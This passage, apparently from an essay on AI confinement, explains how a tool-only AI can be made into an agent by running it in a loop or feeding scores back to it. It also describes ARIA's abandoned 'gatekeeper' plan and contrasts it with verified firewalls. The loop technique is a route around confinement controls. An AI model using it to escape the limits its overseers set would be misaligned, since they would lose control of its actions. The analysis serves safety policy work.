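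### How a tool becomes an agent

Hatfield-Dodds also considers a company that offers only tools, meaning AI that answers requests but never acts. Someone can ask the tool for a robot's best action, written as commands, and send those commands to the robot. Repeating this in a loop turns the tool into an agent and takes only a few lines of code.

A strict confinement scheme partly prevents people from turning a confined AI into an agent by running it in a loop. The AI could not deliver an answer to "Which action is best?" because that question has no specification that a proof checker can use. Running a theorem prover in a loop produces more theorems, not a robot that chooses its own movements. Limiting the AI to an approved list of specifications would be safer still, because the customer could not supply a new one on each pass through the loop.

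The objection is much stronger if the operators accept metric-scored work. A customer could have the robot run each program the AI wrote, score the result and send the score back with a request for a better program. Karpathy's autoresearch already works this way, with a training script in place of the robot's program. A scheme that allows scores would therefore have to control who builds the feedback loop as well as what the AI delivers.

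### ARIA's change of course

ARIA worked on the institutional side of confinement, then changed its plan. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), it planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the real-world consequences of another AI's actions. ARIA hoped to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

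Ammann gives two reasons for abandoning that route. Frontier AI progressed faster than the programme had expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA moved £18 million it had set aside for adapting AI models into tools for formal proof, and it now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cyber security.

Dalrymple explained the first reason in the 2025 interview. The programme was about to choose teams to develop specialised AI for its workflow, but Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected. General models would probably soon have most of the necessary skills, so paying a dedicated team to develop them was worth much less. The rapid improvement in proof-writing since then suggests that this judgement was sound.

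Neither reason is evidence that the technical idea fails. Faster progress made it easier to find an AI that could write the proofs, and once agreement was no longer expected, there was no way to make companies use the gatekeeper. A verified firewall protects whoever installs it, even if every AI company ignores ARIA, whereas a gatekeeper protects people only from AIs whose developers use one.

ARIA was pessimistic about agreement before the employees' letter and Amodei's proposals made some kind of limit on AI research more plausible. But neither proposal would bring back the gatekeeper. A company could wait 90 days, pass its tests and then release a chatbot whose answers nobody had proved safe.
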